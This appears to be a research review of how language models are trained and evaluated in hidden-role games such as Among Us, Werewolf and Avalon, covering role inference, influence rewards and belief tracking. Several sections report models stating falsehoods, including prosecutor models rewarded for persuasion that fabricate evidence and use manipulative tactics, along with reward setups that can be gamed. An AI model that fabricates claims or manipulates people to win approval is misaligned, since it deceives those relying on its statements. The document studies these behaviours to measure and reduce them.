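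Models without game training seldom lie as crewmates. *Telling FIBS* (2026) had to instruct models to state falsehoods to collect examples of lying crewmates, and *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* found vagueness much more common than outright falsehood. This suggests that game training is a cause of crewmates' false statements, but a small model may also misremember what it saw. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether the problem would persist in larger models.

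Larger models do make unsupported statements. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play 270 games similar to Among Us, with five crewmates and one impostor. A program compared what players said with the record of where they had been and whom they had seen. Of the crewmates' checkable claims about places and sightings, 15.1% were false. In addition, 11.5% of accusations were based neither on anything the accuser had seen nor on an earlier accusation in the same meeting. GPT-5.5 was the most successful crewmate, winning 81% of its games, yet 16.4% of its claims about places and sightings were false.

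These models had not been trained to persuade, so most of their false claims were probably mistakes. These false claims show that a bigger model does not automatically give reliable testimony, but they cannot show what effect rewarding models for influencing others would have.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) measured that effect outside hidden-role games. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was how far a simulated juror moved towards conviction. When the juror began at a 10% chance of convicting, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. This reward is cruder than the one in Among Us because a prosecutor earns it whether or not the accused is guilty, but neither reward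 depends on whether the evidence is real.

Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their fabricated claims were true. The models accepted some as genuine evidence, and accepted more after further training on persuasion, even when the claims stayed the same. They made this error more often when asked during the trial than when asked separately. Some fabrications were therefore not deliberate lies, because the models did not recognize them as invented.

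Teaching the models to recognize fabrications made them almost perfectly accurate at it, but they used manipulative tactics about as often as before. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of manipulative tactic they used cut the number of such tactics by more than half, though it also made the models somewhat less persuasive. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts.

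A similar penalty would be easier to apply in Among Us than in most conversations, because the program tracks where everyone was. Yuan and colleagues already check claims automatically and suggest training agents to base their statements on what they have seen. Sarkar and colleagues name truthfulness as a goal for future work because they think crewmates that say whatever is most convincing could be dangerous outside the game.

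### What a role label teaches

The listening loss gives the model the correct answer after every message, much as the role labels did in Hidden Agenda. The model's success shows that a small network can learn to predict the impostor from what a crewmate has seen and heard, but not that it would learn this just by playing to win. In this experiment, playing to win destroyed the model's ability to make these predictions.

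Listening training raised the rate at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model named the true impostor from 20% to 62%. The original rate was below chance, since a crewmate who chose at random among the other survivors would be right at least a third of the time. This may be partly because the model could abstain.

It is less clear what information the model learned to use. After the same training, a model with 169 million parameters reached 60% and one with 7 billion reached 65%. The larger model is about forty times the size but gained only 5 percentage points, so the predictions may rely mostly on simple clues, such as who was near the body. The training games also contained little useful discussion, because the players moved at random and the untrained model wrote their messages, which were mostly unfocused.

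Some of those messages could have contained a different kind of clue, a slip that gave away the speaker's role. In one sample game, the impostor told the group, "It's my hope to remain the Imposter." A listener that picks up on such slips will predict roles well, but it may learn little about judging a careful liar. Sarkar and colleagues did not report how accuracy changed when they removed the messages, so it is unknown how much of the accuracy came from listening in the everyday sense.

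The design has one advantage over the earlier deception module of Aitchison and colleagues, where one network predicted roles and another chose the moves. Here, the survey uses the same probabilities as the actual vote, so a crewmate's measured belief directly affects how it votes. But the survey can't be used to separate beliefs from voting plans. A crewmate who suspects Blue but intends to join a majority against Orange would appear to believe that Orange is the impostor. The reward for winning also acts on these probabilities and may favor a decisive vote, while the listening loss favors an honest estimate. Sarkar and colleagues reported how often the predictions were right, but not whether predictions given a 60% probability were right 60% of the time.

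An agent can revise a belief in the right direction without reasoning soundly. Blue turned against Red after hearing a false account of Blue's own death, and the survey would have recorded that change as an improvement.

The speaking reward depends on what other players believe, but the program measures those beliefs, so the speaker never has to predict them. Sarkar and colleagues found that naming a player generally made others more likely to vote against that player. A crewmate that always names its main suspect could therefore earn much of the reward without beliefs about what other players believe. Researchers could look for such beliefs by varying which listeners are already convinced and checking whether the speaker changes its message.

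## Does rewarding wins teach role inference, or must beliefs be rewarded?

When Sarkar and colleagues trained Among Us crewmates only to win, the crewmates lost the ability to name the impostor, though this result comes from one small model in one game. Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found rewards for winning unreliable in experiments on six games. They then rewarded role inference and influence separately, which shows more clearly what each reward teaches.

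### Training on wins alone

In each of the six games, one player learned while the other players were fixed language models. The learner's role varied, and the learner received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. The games included Spyfall, in which a spy hides that they don't know a secret location, and Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, in which players use clues to find a murderer.

| Game | Average reward | Reward at the end | Course of training |
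|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | not given | 0.38 | peaked at 0.88 |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | close to the start | no lasting rise |
| Avalon | 0.25 | 0.39 | started at 0.23 |
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | 0.63 | highest overall |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | 0.50 | mostly flat |
| Deception | 0.48 | 0.50 | peaked at 0.75 |

Zhang and colleagues count Secret Hitler as the clearest success, but the learner's final reward there is barely above its average for the run, so the game may have been easy for the learner from the start. In Avalon, the reward rises by 16 points, though the low average means the learner spent most of the run near its starting level.

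The peaks may be due to chance. The values 0.88, 0.75, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.38 are all close to multiples of one eighth, as they would be if each point on the curve averaged eight games. A player who wins half of all games wins at least seven out of eight about 3.5% of the time, so a hundred such points would contain a few high peaks even without any learning.

The basic difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which of many actions deserve credit for a result. Zhang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which plays a group of games and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If the learner wins two games out of eight, each win scores +1.73 and each loss −0.58. Training makes everything the learner wrote in the two wins more likely, including a vote against an innocent player whom the others happened to spare.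 It makes everything the learner wrote in the six losses less likely, including correct accusations that nobody believed. If the learner wins or loses all eight, every game scores zero and it learns nothing from them.

Suppose voting for a werewolf instead of a villager raises a side's chance of winning from 40% to 50%. Results vary so much from game to game that this difference would reach two standard errors only after about 200 games with each kind of vote. A reward for the vote itself would show the difference after one game.

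### Rewarding correct predictions

Zhang and colleagues next gave models partial game transcripts and rewarded them for predicting each player's side in Avalon or the set of werewolves in Werewolf. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf. Other models gained 6 to 11 percentage points in Avalon and 9 to 21 in Werewolf. Scores also improved in all four further Werewolf runs, by 15 to 36 points.

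The Avalon scores should be compared with the baseline of calling everyone loyal, which is right for three out of five players, or 60%, in a five-player game. If the transcripts came from games of that size, the untrained model scored below this baseline, and part of its gain from training only brought it up to 60%.

In early Avalon runs with DeepSeek-7B, changes to the reward that helped the model find spies could make it misjudge loyal players. Zhang and colleagues switched to a reward for plain accuracy, and they call one curve in the paper a "placeholder" until the new run is finished. The paper lists Llama-3.1-8B among its models but discusses no results for it, and the list omits DeepSeek-7B.

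They also broke down one run of Qwen2.5-7B by how far the game had progressed. The Avalon scores are the share of sides the model predicted correctly. The Werewolf scores use F1, which penalizes both missed werewolves and false accusations:

F1 = 2 × correct names ÷ (names given + actual werewolves)

For example, a player who names three suspects when there are three werewolves, and is right about two, scores 4/6, or 0.67.

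| Stage of the game | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, mission 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Avalon, mission 2 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Avalon, mission 3 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Training improved the model's predictions roughly three times as much on later days as on the first. Before training, its predictions got worse as the transcript grew, and afterwards they were much better on later days than on the first. A model can raise its score without learning to use evidence, for example by learning the required answer format or that most players are innocent. But either would help about as much on the first day as on the third, so neither would explain the larger gains on later days.

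The model may still have learned only simple rules, such as suspecting everyone who was on a failed mission. A failed mission is hard evidence, so applying that rule doesn't require understanding what the players said. The later stages also include only games that had not already ended, and these may differ from the rest.

### Why the Assassin learned from wins

Zhang and colleagues repeated the outcome-only Avalon training with the learner kept in a single role each time. The learner clearly improved as the Assassin, although the reward never revealed who Merlin was. It made no steady progress as Merlin, an ordinary Resistance member or an ordinary spy.

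The Assassin's reward depends heavily on inferring who Merlin is. Suppose the spies win 30% of games through failed missions, and the Assassin has to guess in the rest. With a blind guess among three players, the spies win 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3, or 53% of all games. An Assassin who finds Merlin 60% of the time raises this to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. The guess ends the game without a vote, whereas a Resistance member who infers roles equally well still has to convince the others before that inference affects the result.

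The Assassin's messages quickly became shorter, apparently because talking did little to help it win. It learned to agree briefly during discussions and missions and then make its guess. Longer written reasoning therefore can't explain the gain.

But Zhang and colleagues report how often the Assassin's side won, not how often the Assassin named Merlin, so some of the gain may come from better results in the missions. Finding Merlin also doesn't require much understanding of other minds, since Chuchro's classifier matched human Assassins using four facts about each candidate's votes and proposals.

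*AgentJet* (2026), which presents a training system of that name, reports a similar contrast in Werewolf with a reward for winning. Training only the seer raised the win rate from 38.5% to 46.5%, while training only the witch or the hunter barely helped. The paper attributes this to the witch and hunter having fewer decisions to learn from. But the Assassin has only one decision that matters, so how directly a decision settles the game may matter more than how many decisions a role makes.

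### Rewarding influence

Zhang and colleagues used One Night Werewolf for one of their two tests of influence. The learner played the Minion, who knows which player is the Werewolf and wins when the werewolves win. The Minion picked an innocent player as its target, and its reward rose when other players voted for that target and not for the Werewolf.

In Avalon, the learner made one statement about a proposed mission team. The other players voted once without seeing the statement and again after reading it. The reward depended on whether the second vote produced the desired result, with a bonus for votes that had moved in that direction. Like Sarkar and colleagues' speaking reward, this reward compares the listeners before and after a message.

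The table gives the gains in percentage points between the first 20 and the last 20 training steps.

| Model | Minion: votes for the target | Minion: werewolf wins | Avalon: desired team vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7 | 48.0 | 16.3 |

The Avalon results are better evidence of influence than a Minion's score. A Minion can raise its score without persuading anyone, by predicting whom the others already suspect and picking that player as its target. In Avalon, the first vote shows how the players would have voted without the learners' statements, and those statements moved more votes in the desired direction as training went on.

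The Minion results don't reliably rank the models. Across four repeated runs with Qwen2.5-7B, gains in votes for the target ranged from 7 to 26 points, almost as widely as they did between models.

Zhang and colleagues argue that influence is useful only if it rests on sound beliefs. They tested this without any training by asking models on the villagers' side in Werewolf to write down their beliefs about roles, plan how to influence the other players, or do both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games with neither instruction, 12% when it only planned its influence, 30% when it only wrote down beliefs, and 34% when it did both. But the other four models all won more often with planning alone than with neither instruction, though not all by a clear margin, so the evidence that planning alone hurts comes from a single model.

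### Training a whole team

In their last training experiment, Zhang and colleagues had one model control every player on a side. They rewarded correct role predictions, influence over votes and helpful events such as voting out a werewolf. They penalized invalid answers and illegally revealing secret information. The program recorded wins but did not reward them.

The team's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% with nine players, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. No run that rewarded only wins came close, but those runs trained a single player among fixed teammates, so the comparison changes both the reward and the number of learners. Zhang and colleagues mention that rewarding wins was unstable in preliminary team runs but give no figures. In *AgentJet*, training the whole village team on wins alone raised its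 win rate from 23.9% to 41.6%, a larger gain than from training only the seer, so some of the improvement may come from training teammates together.

The win rate is also not an entirely separate test of the belief and influence rewards, because villagers win by voting out werewolves and the model also received a reward for doing so. Without runs that drop one part of the reward at a time, it is unclear how much the belief reward contributed.

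Some of the measured improvement in role inference may come from the model giving usable answers more often. In six-player Werewolf, the role-prediction score rose from about 0.05 to 0.70. With two werewolves, a villager who names two other players at random scores 0.40 on average, so the untrained model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

### Winning without knowing every role

Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained nine-player villagers against werewolves controlled by nine other models, playing 100 games against each. The villagers won most games against every model, from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. Yet the F1 score of their role predictions was only 0.52 to 0.64.

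Villagers who know very different amounts can get F1 scores in this range. If three of the nine players are werewolves, a villager who knows nothing and accuses all eight others scores 2 × 3 ÷ (8 + 3), or 0.55. One who names a single suspect and is always right scores only 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.50, yet could vote correctly every day.

The villagers need only one correct target per vote. If the seer identifies that target, most of them don't have to infer anything from behavior. They also need to vote together. Other players followed the trained villagers' intended votes 58% to 73% of the time, and votes removed 62% to 91% of all werewolves.

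F1 and win rate had a correlation of about 0.9 across the nine opponents. Better inference may have produced more wins, or both scores may have risen against werewolves who gave themselves away, since they are easier to identify and to beat. All the villagers used one trained model and the werewolves another, so the villagers may also have recognized teammates by their style. Mixing the models within each team would rule this out.

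The paper also reports that human evaluators preferred complete games played by the trained villagers to those played by the original model. On a scale from 1 to 5, training raised the average rating for role inference from 1.35 to 2.25 and for overall value from 1.43 to 2.52, so even the better games scored below the middle of the scale. The difference in how human the play seemed was small enough to be due to chance.

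People probably didn't produce most of these ratings. The paper says that all 178 came from invited human participants, but it also describes a "scalable evaluator" that overlaps with one of the opponents, Qwen3.7-Plus, which suggests that the evaluator was a language model. The scalable part consisted of 74 pairs of games, which would account for 148 ratings and leave 30 for people, though the paper never gives this breakdown. Repeating the analysis without Qwen3.7-Plus's games hardly changed the results, which addresses favoritism towards that opponent but not who did the rating. The evaluators also saw every player's true role, which may have influenced their judgment of the villagers' reasoning.

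### When rewarding wins was enough

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the negative result of Zhang and colleagues but report a more favorable one. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two games about secret words, Undercover and Insider. The model first imitated moves from 292 games won by stronger models, which raised its win rate against Gemma-3-27B from 33% to 57%. GRPO training on wins and losses, with a penalty for unreadable moves, then raised it to 81%. When the model played for the majority, the share of its votes that went to a hidden opponent rose from 63% to 82%.

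He and colleagues repeated the training with ten more models, using half as many games per update, and all ten improved. They won 75% of their games on average, and 76% to 82% of their votes went to hidden opponents.

Several features of the training may explain the difference. The model could already play sensibly when reinforcement learning began. It learned in one seat, with fixed teammates and a fixed, stronger opponent. For each update, the program dealt 36 games and played each deal eight times, so it could compare good and bad play from the same starting position. The 180 updates used almost 52,000 games, enough for even a weak signal to accumulate. He and colleagues did not test these features one at a time against the conditions in the six-game study.

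However, villagers can vote better without getting better at inferring roles. After training, the seer revealed inspection results in 63% of speeches, up from 35%, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, also up from 35%. Near-copies of earlier speeches rose from 19% to 43% of all speeches. In one game, the seer cleared one player and complained that two others were pushing the group to target Shirley. The remaining villagers, including Shirley, repeated the complaint word for word, and all four voted out a werewolf.

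Following a genuine seer is good play, but three of the four villagers in that game may have done so without inferring anything. Copying the seer can't fully explain the better voting, since votes also improved in games that had no seer and were not used in training. He and colleagues counted votes but did not ask for role predictions, so their results show that rewarding wins can teach a team to vote well, but not how much each player learned about the others.

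In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) needed more than a reward for winning. They trained Qwen3-4B on the results of Werewolf games in which it played every seat, with smaller rewards for players eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. One side wins every game of Werewolf however badly both sides play, so a model that plays both sides keeps receiving credit for bad speeches. Training failed without three measures to limit this: Jiang and colleagues started from games by human experts, used GPT-5 to cancel the credit for unnatural or poorly reasoned turns, and stopped training when quality began to collapse.

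The paper also reports that surviving villagers recognized deception in 51% of cases, compared with 34% for eliminated villagers. Because this compares players after training, it doesn't show that training improved recognition. Recognizing deception also may not be what kept the survivors alive.

Rewarding wins can quickly correct obvious mistakes. In its AgentJet tutorial, ModelScope trained Qwen2-7B to play the werewolves, and the model reached a win rate of about 60% in roughly 20 training steps. The original model tended to admit it was a werewolf when the group voted it out, while the trained model kept up the pretense and protected its teammates.

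### What a belief reward can miss

Rewarding beliefs can also reward luck. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, illustrate this with an object hidden under one of four cups. After a player has lifted two cups without finding the object, it is equally likely to be under either of the remaining two. If the reward compares beliefs with the true answer, a player who confidently names the right cup gets a higher reward than a player who correctly says that both remain possible.

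Zhang and colleagues' accuracy and F1 rewards have this weakness because they score a list of names, not how sure the model is. The listening loss in Among Us avoids it on average because it scores probabilities.

Sin and colleagues instead calculated the correct probabilities from the evidence. They rewarded agents for gathering more evidence while several answers were possible and for answering once only one remained. This worked in visual puzzles where each observation rules answers in or out with certainty. In Werewolf, the rules don't supply the likelihoods that this calculation needs.

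Before this training, the models often did not act on their stated beliefs. When the evidence was insufficient and they had just written that several answers were possible, they still chose one 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and task. After training, they did so at most 2.2% of the time. They had learned to act on their stated beliefs, though those beliefs were not consistently more accurate than before. Rewarding only the final answer lowered accuracy on average.

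A designer can also reward the reasoning behind a belief. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) trained a Werewolf agent with a reward for basing its deductions about roles on what players had done, and the agent won less often when trained without this reward.

A belief reward may raise accuracy on the kind of questions used in training without teaching the model to infer beliefs more generally. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers about what characters in stories and conversations believe. Training raised accuracy on one set of questions from 27% to 92%. On a different set not used in training, trained models scored between 57% and 62%, about the same as the untrained model's 59%. A model trained on another set correctly answered 94% of questions about what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks, but only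 73% of the simplest questions, which asked about a single character's belief.

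## How can belief tracking be told from shortcuts?

A player can give correct answers about hidden roles without tracking anyone's beliefs. A shortcut is a simple rule, such as "vote for whoever sounds nervous", that works in one set of games but fails when the link between the clue and the role changes. The table lists five kinds of evidence for belief tracking, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | A shortcut that could produce it | A test that would expose the shortcut |
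|---|---|---|
| The player's side wins | Letting teammates do the work, or facing opponents who give themselves away | Score single decisions and compare them with random play |
| The player names the right roles | Suspecting whoever uses or attracts accusing words | Add a role that makes the same clue point elsewhere |
| The player's probabilities are calibrated and move with the evidence | Giving everyone the same probability, then raising it for whoever the last speaker named | Compare with a constant guess, and change the order of the speeches |
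| The player knows what another player believes | Assuming that others believe what it believes itself | Ask when the two players know different things |
| The player chooses differently when someone changes its belief | Picking any name that stands out in the prompt | Put the same name in the prompt without the suspicion |

A private convention between agents can defeat several of these tests at once. In one such convention, Among Us crewmates stayed silent and voted for the only player who spoke.

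### What wins leave out

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, compared players' wins with their beliefs in more than 8,700 text-based games of Among Us. The players were 21 language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. At every meeting, each player had to estimate how likely each of the others was to be an impostor, once before anyone spoke and again just before the vote.

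In games between different models, win rate as crewmates had a correlation of 0.81 with the accuracy of the models' beliefs. But it correlated slightly more, at 0.83, with how strongly the crewmates' votes converged on one target. Crewmates may converge because each has reached the same conclusion or because they all copy the first accuser, and the win rate is the same either way. For impostors, the correlation between winning and lowering the crewmates' suspicion was only 0.22. An impostor can also win by killing efficiently or by hiding until time runs out.

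*Beyond Survival* (2025) proposes scoring models on their decisions instead of their results. The tests cover the stance a model takes in discussion, its votes and the roles it infers for its opponents. Roughly half of the models scored below 0.50.

### When looking suspicious proves nothing

In ordinary Werewolf, players who seem evasive or aggressive are more likely to be werewolves, so villagers can do well by voting for whoever seems most suspicious. To break this link, Mittal added a third side to *Triadic Werewolf*, a lone Jester who wins only if the group votes them out, which makes everyone else lose. The Jester therefore tries to look like a werewolf. The other nine players are six villagers, a doctor and two werewolves. Mittal left out the seer, whose findings would let villagers tell the Jester from a werewolf without relying on behavior.

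When another villager replaced the Jester in a control experiment with GPT-4.1, the villagers won all 11 games. With the Jester, the villagers won 35% of games, the Jester won 58% and the werewolves won 8%. Without the Jester, the villagers apparently needed to do little more than vote for suspicious players to win every game.

They could have reasoned well and still collapsed, though. After every speech, the other players rated how suspicious it was, and the Jester and the werewolves scored about the same. Suppose the villagers correctly narrow their suspects to these three, cannot tell them apart, and vote them out in random order. They win only if the Jester comes last, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise, the Jester wins. These odds ignore deaths at night, but they are close to the actual results.

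Mittal also had DeepSeek-V3.1 guess the roles from the public transcripts of 54 games. It identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than chance among the four roles. Mittal concludes that nothing in the transcripts distinguishes a Jester from a werewolf. One model's failure can't establish that, but if it is true, villagers could not have gained much by reasoning more about the Jester's goal.

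The werewolves' votes are better evidence, because the werewolves know each other. If a very suspicious player is not their partner, that player is probably the Jester, so the werewolves should vote for someone else. Their prompt included a warning not to vote someone out just for looking suspicious. GPT-4.1's werewolves nevertheless voted out the Jester on the first day in 13 of 20 games. The rate was 20% to 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 30% to 40% for Llama-3.3-70B.

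The Jester had the same name in all of these games. When Mittal dealt the roles at random, GPT-4.1's rate rose to as much as 93%, so the werewolves had not simply learned to vote for a name. A more likely explanation is a habit from ordinary Werewolf, where a werewolf does well to join a majority against someone who is not their partner. With a Jester in the game, the same vote can lose the game immediately.

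The werewolves had the relevant rule available but did not apply it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests for a similar weakness outside games. Some of its tests use two-sentence stories in which a character lacks some information, such as the fact that groceries have a hidden defect. One question asks whether the character is likely to know about the defect. Others ask the model to predict or judge the character's behavior, which requires it to use its answer to the first question.

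All three models in Mittal's study date from 2024 or 2025, so the results do not show how current models would vote. The design remains useful because a stronger model cannot pass the test by getting better at spotting suspicious behavior.

### How much can a calculation get from the same evidence?

Comparing a model with a program that calculates role beliefs explicitly can show how much of the available evidence the model leaves unused. Rahimirad and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle. Two of five players are spies. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and so does one with Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain one spy, so Eve is loyal and each of the others has a 50% probability of being a spy. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to work out that Eve is loyal. In the sample answer, the model gives every player 50%, which is right for four of the five. This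 answer would score well on a test that graded each player separately, even though it is wrong about the only player whose role is certain.

Their Avalon agent avoids such errors with a factor graph, a network that links uncertain facts through constraints, such as there being exactly two spies. A neural network trained on more than 100,000 recorded games, without their conversations, uses the teams, votes and mission results to estimate how likely each player is to be a spy. The language model reads the conversation and judges only whether suspicion of a player should rise, fall or stay the same. The agent approves a team only if it estimates that each member is probably loyal, so its votes follow from its beliefs by design.

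Teams of four such agents won 75% of their games against pairs of spies controlled by other programs. Teams of the full-size, 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which worked out roles in its own text, won 71%. Each kind of team played 80 games, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Teams of o4-mini won 40%. The calculation therefore helped weaker models a great deal, while adding little to what the strongest model in the study could do alone.

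The advantage of the graph was clearest with small models. When Rahimirad and colleagues used it without the language model's judgments, the agents won 75% of their games even with an 8-billion-parameter model writing the speeches. When they used only the language model's judgments, performance dropped sharply with smaller models. Like DeepRole's results, this suggests that moves and votes contain much of the evidence. Conversation still helped the agents become confident in their beliefs by the third round instead of the fourth or fifth, and it made a larger difference against human spies than against artificial ones.

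In the human study, three agents and one person played against two human spies. Teams with the graph-based agents won 10 of 15 games, and teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). The evidence from single decisions is stronger, because the graph-based agents' votes were better than the humans' votes at separating clean teams from those with a spy.

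CSP4SDG, the program by Xu and colleagues that separates logic from assumptions about behavior, also converts conversation into constraints. A language model sorts what happens into four types:

- Evidence fixes a role, as when the game reveals a victim's card.
- A phenomenon limits the possibilities. For example, a mission with one fail card had at least one spy on it.
- An assertion is a direct claim, such as "I am Percival".
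- A hypothesis is a weaker sign, such as a vote against someone or a vague suspicion.

The first two types rule out assignments of roles, and the program scores the remaining ones like this:

score = w^(number of assertions that would be true) × (1 + total weight of the hypotheses that would be true)

Dividing each score by the sum of all scores gives a probability. Because w is much larger than 1, direct claims count for far more than suspicions. This also makes the program easy to deceive, since a spy who claims to be Percival gets a large bonus unless other evidence or a rival claim counts against the claim. The weight of a hypothesis depends on how much uncertainty it would remove.

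The table shows how often each method identified a player's exact role in games where no loyal player lied about their role. The rows differ in whose private knowledge the method could use. The calculation in the last two columns includes all four types.

| Point of view | Random guess | Language model alone | Language model shown the calculation | Calculation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, public evidence only | 27% | 14% | 19% | 34% |
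| Avalon, Merlin | 40% | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Avalon, Percival | 40% | 16% | 48% | 76% |
| Avalon, ordinary loyal player | 33% | 13% | 12% | 60% |
| Mafia, public evidence only | 68% | 56% | 69% | 73% |

The language model received the complete chat and the public record, yet it did worse than random guessing in every row. Missing evidence can't explain that, because a player with no evidence could still guess at random. The model may have treated the spies' claims as true or failed to account for how many players have each role.

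Xu and colleagues also put the calculated probabilities and the most likely assignment into the model's prompt, so it could have matched the last column by copying. More surprisingly, it usually improved but still fell well short of the calculation in Avalon, and as an ordinary loyal player it did not improve at all. So the model had trouble both drawing conclusions from the evidence and using conclusions it was given. A stronger model might do better at either.

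### Calibrated probabilities can be uninformative

Beliefs are calibrated if things that a player considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A crewmate who faces four others, one of them the impostor, can give each a 25% chance of being the impostor in every game and be perfectly calibrated without having noticed anything.

Mirakhor found that in games between different models, stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points on average, depending on the model. This supports the thesis's conclusion that the models' stated beliefs are not distorted. But guessing the same probability every time is off by about 2.2 points on the same measure, so good calibration here does not indicate that the models tracked the evidence.

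A better measure also rewards a player for telling people apart. Mirakhor's accuracy score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate. For the constant guess of 25%, the score is

1 − (¼ × 0.75² + ¾ × 0.25²) = 0.8125

The table compares the models' scores in games against copies of themselves with the scores of a crewmate who gives every living player the same probability. That crewmate's score has two columns because most meetings follow a death, which changes the probability.

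| Players | Constant guess, nobody dead | Constant guess, one crewmate dead | Average of the models | Crewmates win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.871 | 94% |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.883 | 92% |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 46% |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 65% |

The models' probabilities clearly reflected some information about who the impostor was when there was only one, but with two impostors they were about as accurate as those of a player who ignored the whole game, so a score of 0.776 is much weaker than it sounds. The models may still have picked up some real clues, because the score penalizes overconfidence, and a crewmate who rightly suspects someone but is too sure of it can score no better than a constant guess.

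Probabilities should also change when new evidence arrives, but change alone is weak evidence of belief tracking, because a player whose suspicion jumps to whoever the last speaker named will look very responsive. Mirakhor reports that the better detectors changed their beliefs more decisively during discussions. The results from games between copies of the same model do not show this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B changed its beliefs the most of all 21 models and was one of the least accurate, while GPT-5.4 Mini changed its beliefs the least and was one of the more accurate. Across all the models, the more accurate ones tended to have slightly more stable beliefs, but the correlation was only about 0.35 and could be chance with so few models.

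Mirakhor therefore tried to reduce copying. The program keeps what a player saw separate from what others said, and it rejects speeches that describe rooms the speaker never visited. With this checking, the share of crewmates' speeches that only repeated someone else fell from 24.9% to 8.4%, and the share that presented hearsay as the speaker's own observation fell from 2.8% to 0.4%. These safeguards control what players say, but a listener can still believe the last speaker without repeating what they said.

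The program also compares claims about places with its own records and can mark a statement in the listener's prompt as a detected lie, so the model doesn't need to search a long history. But these marks also partly identify the impostor for the model, especially since the program tells impostors to give a false alibi and filters out most false claims by crewmates.

### Knowing what others know

A second-order belief can be correct by accident. If Dev and Elena have seen the same events, Dev can give his own suspicion of Ben as his estimate of Elena's, and he will often be close without having thought about Elena at all. The test therefore has to use players who know different things. For example, a seer who has just found out that Ben is a werewolf is certain of it, but should expect Elena to be about as unsure as she was the day before.

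*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test outside hidden-role games. Two language models talk, then each must independently choose the same answer as the other. The experimenters vary how much each model knows about what the other knows. Only frontier models handled all the conditions. Pairs failed mainly because a model lost track of who knew what, for example by treating private knowledge as shared. A player who made this mistake in Avalon would play Merlin badly, because Merlin has to remember that the other loyal players don't know who the spies are.

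Hidden-role games have produced little evidence on whether agents track beliefs or use shortcuts. None of Mirakhor's eight measures involves asking a player what another player believes. They show whether an impostor's speeches changed the crewmates' suspicion, but not whether the impostor knew how strongly the crewmates suspected it. Rahimirad and colleagues, whose agent models only roles, name second-order beliefs as the next step because roles such as Merlin depend on them.

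Mittal's Jester games provide some indirect evidence. In half of the games, the model wrote down lessons after playing and read them before its next game as the Jester. About 15% of DeepSeek-V3.1's 52 lessons distinguished between looking like a werewolf and looking like a villager, compared with 5% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. One example was advice to vote against someone other than the main suspect. DeepSeek also gained the most from its notes, winning 7 of 10 games as the Jester with them, compared with 3 of 10 without them.

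With so few games, that improvement could be luck. A note about how others will see a move is only a prediction. The program recorded how suspicious every player found each speech, so a researcher could have the Jester predict these ratings and compare its predictions with the actual ratings.

Another approach is to label the reasons behind what players say. *AVCORP* (2026) introduces a collection of Avalon games that links statements to the speakers' layered reasoning about other players. The games leave out Merlin and the other special roles, and one loyal player acts as an investigator. Such labels could help distinguish a model that infers why a spy accuses someone from one that reacts only to the accusation.

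### Showing a model what to believe

If a player's beliefs guide its choices, changing the beliefs should change the choices. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao and colleagues came close to testing this. A separate program follows a nine-player game of Werewolf from each player's point of view and tracks how likely every other player is to have each role. In shadow mode, the program only records these beliefs for later analysis. In active mode, it also adds a summary of them to the player's prompt, such as a list of the top suspects, with a reminder that the summary is an opinion, not the truth.

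The program updates its beliefs on a log-odds scale:

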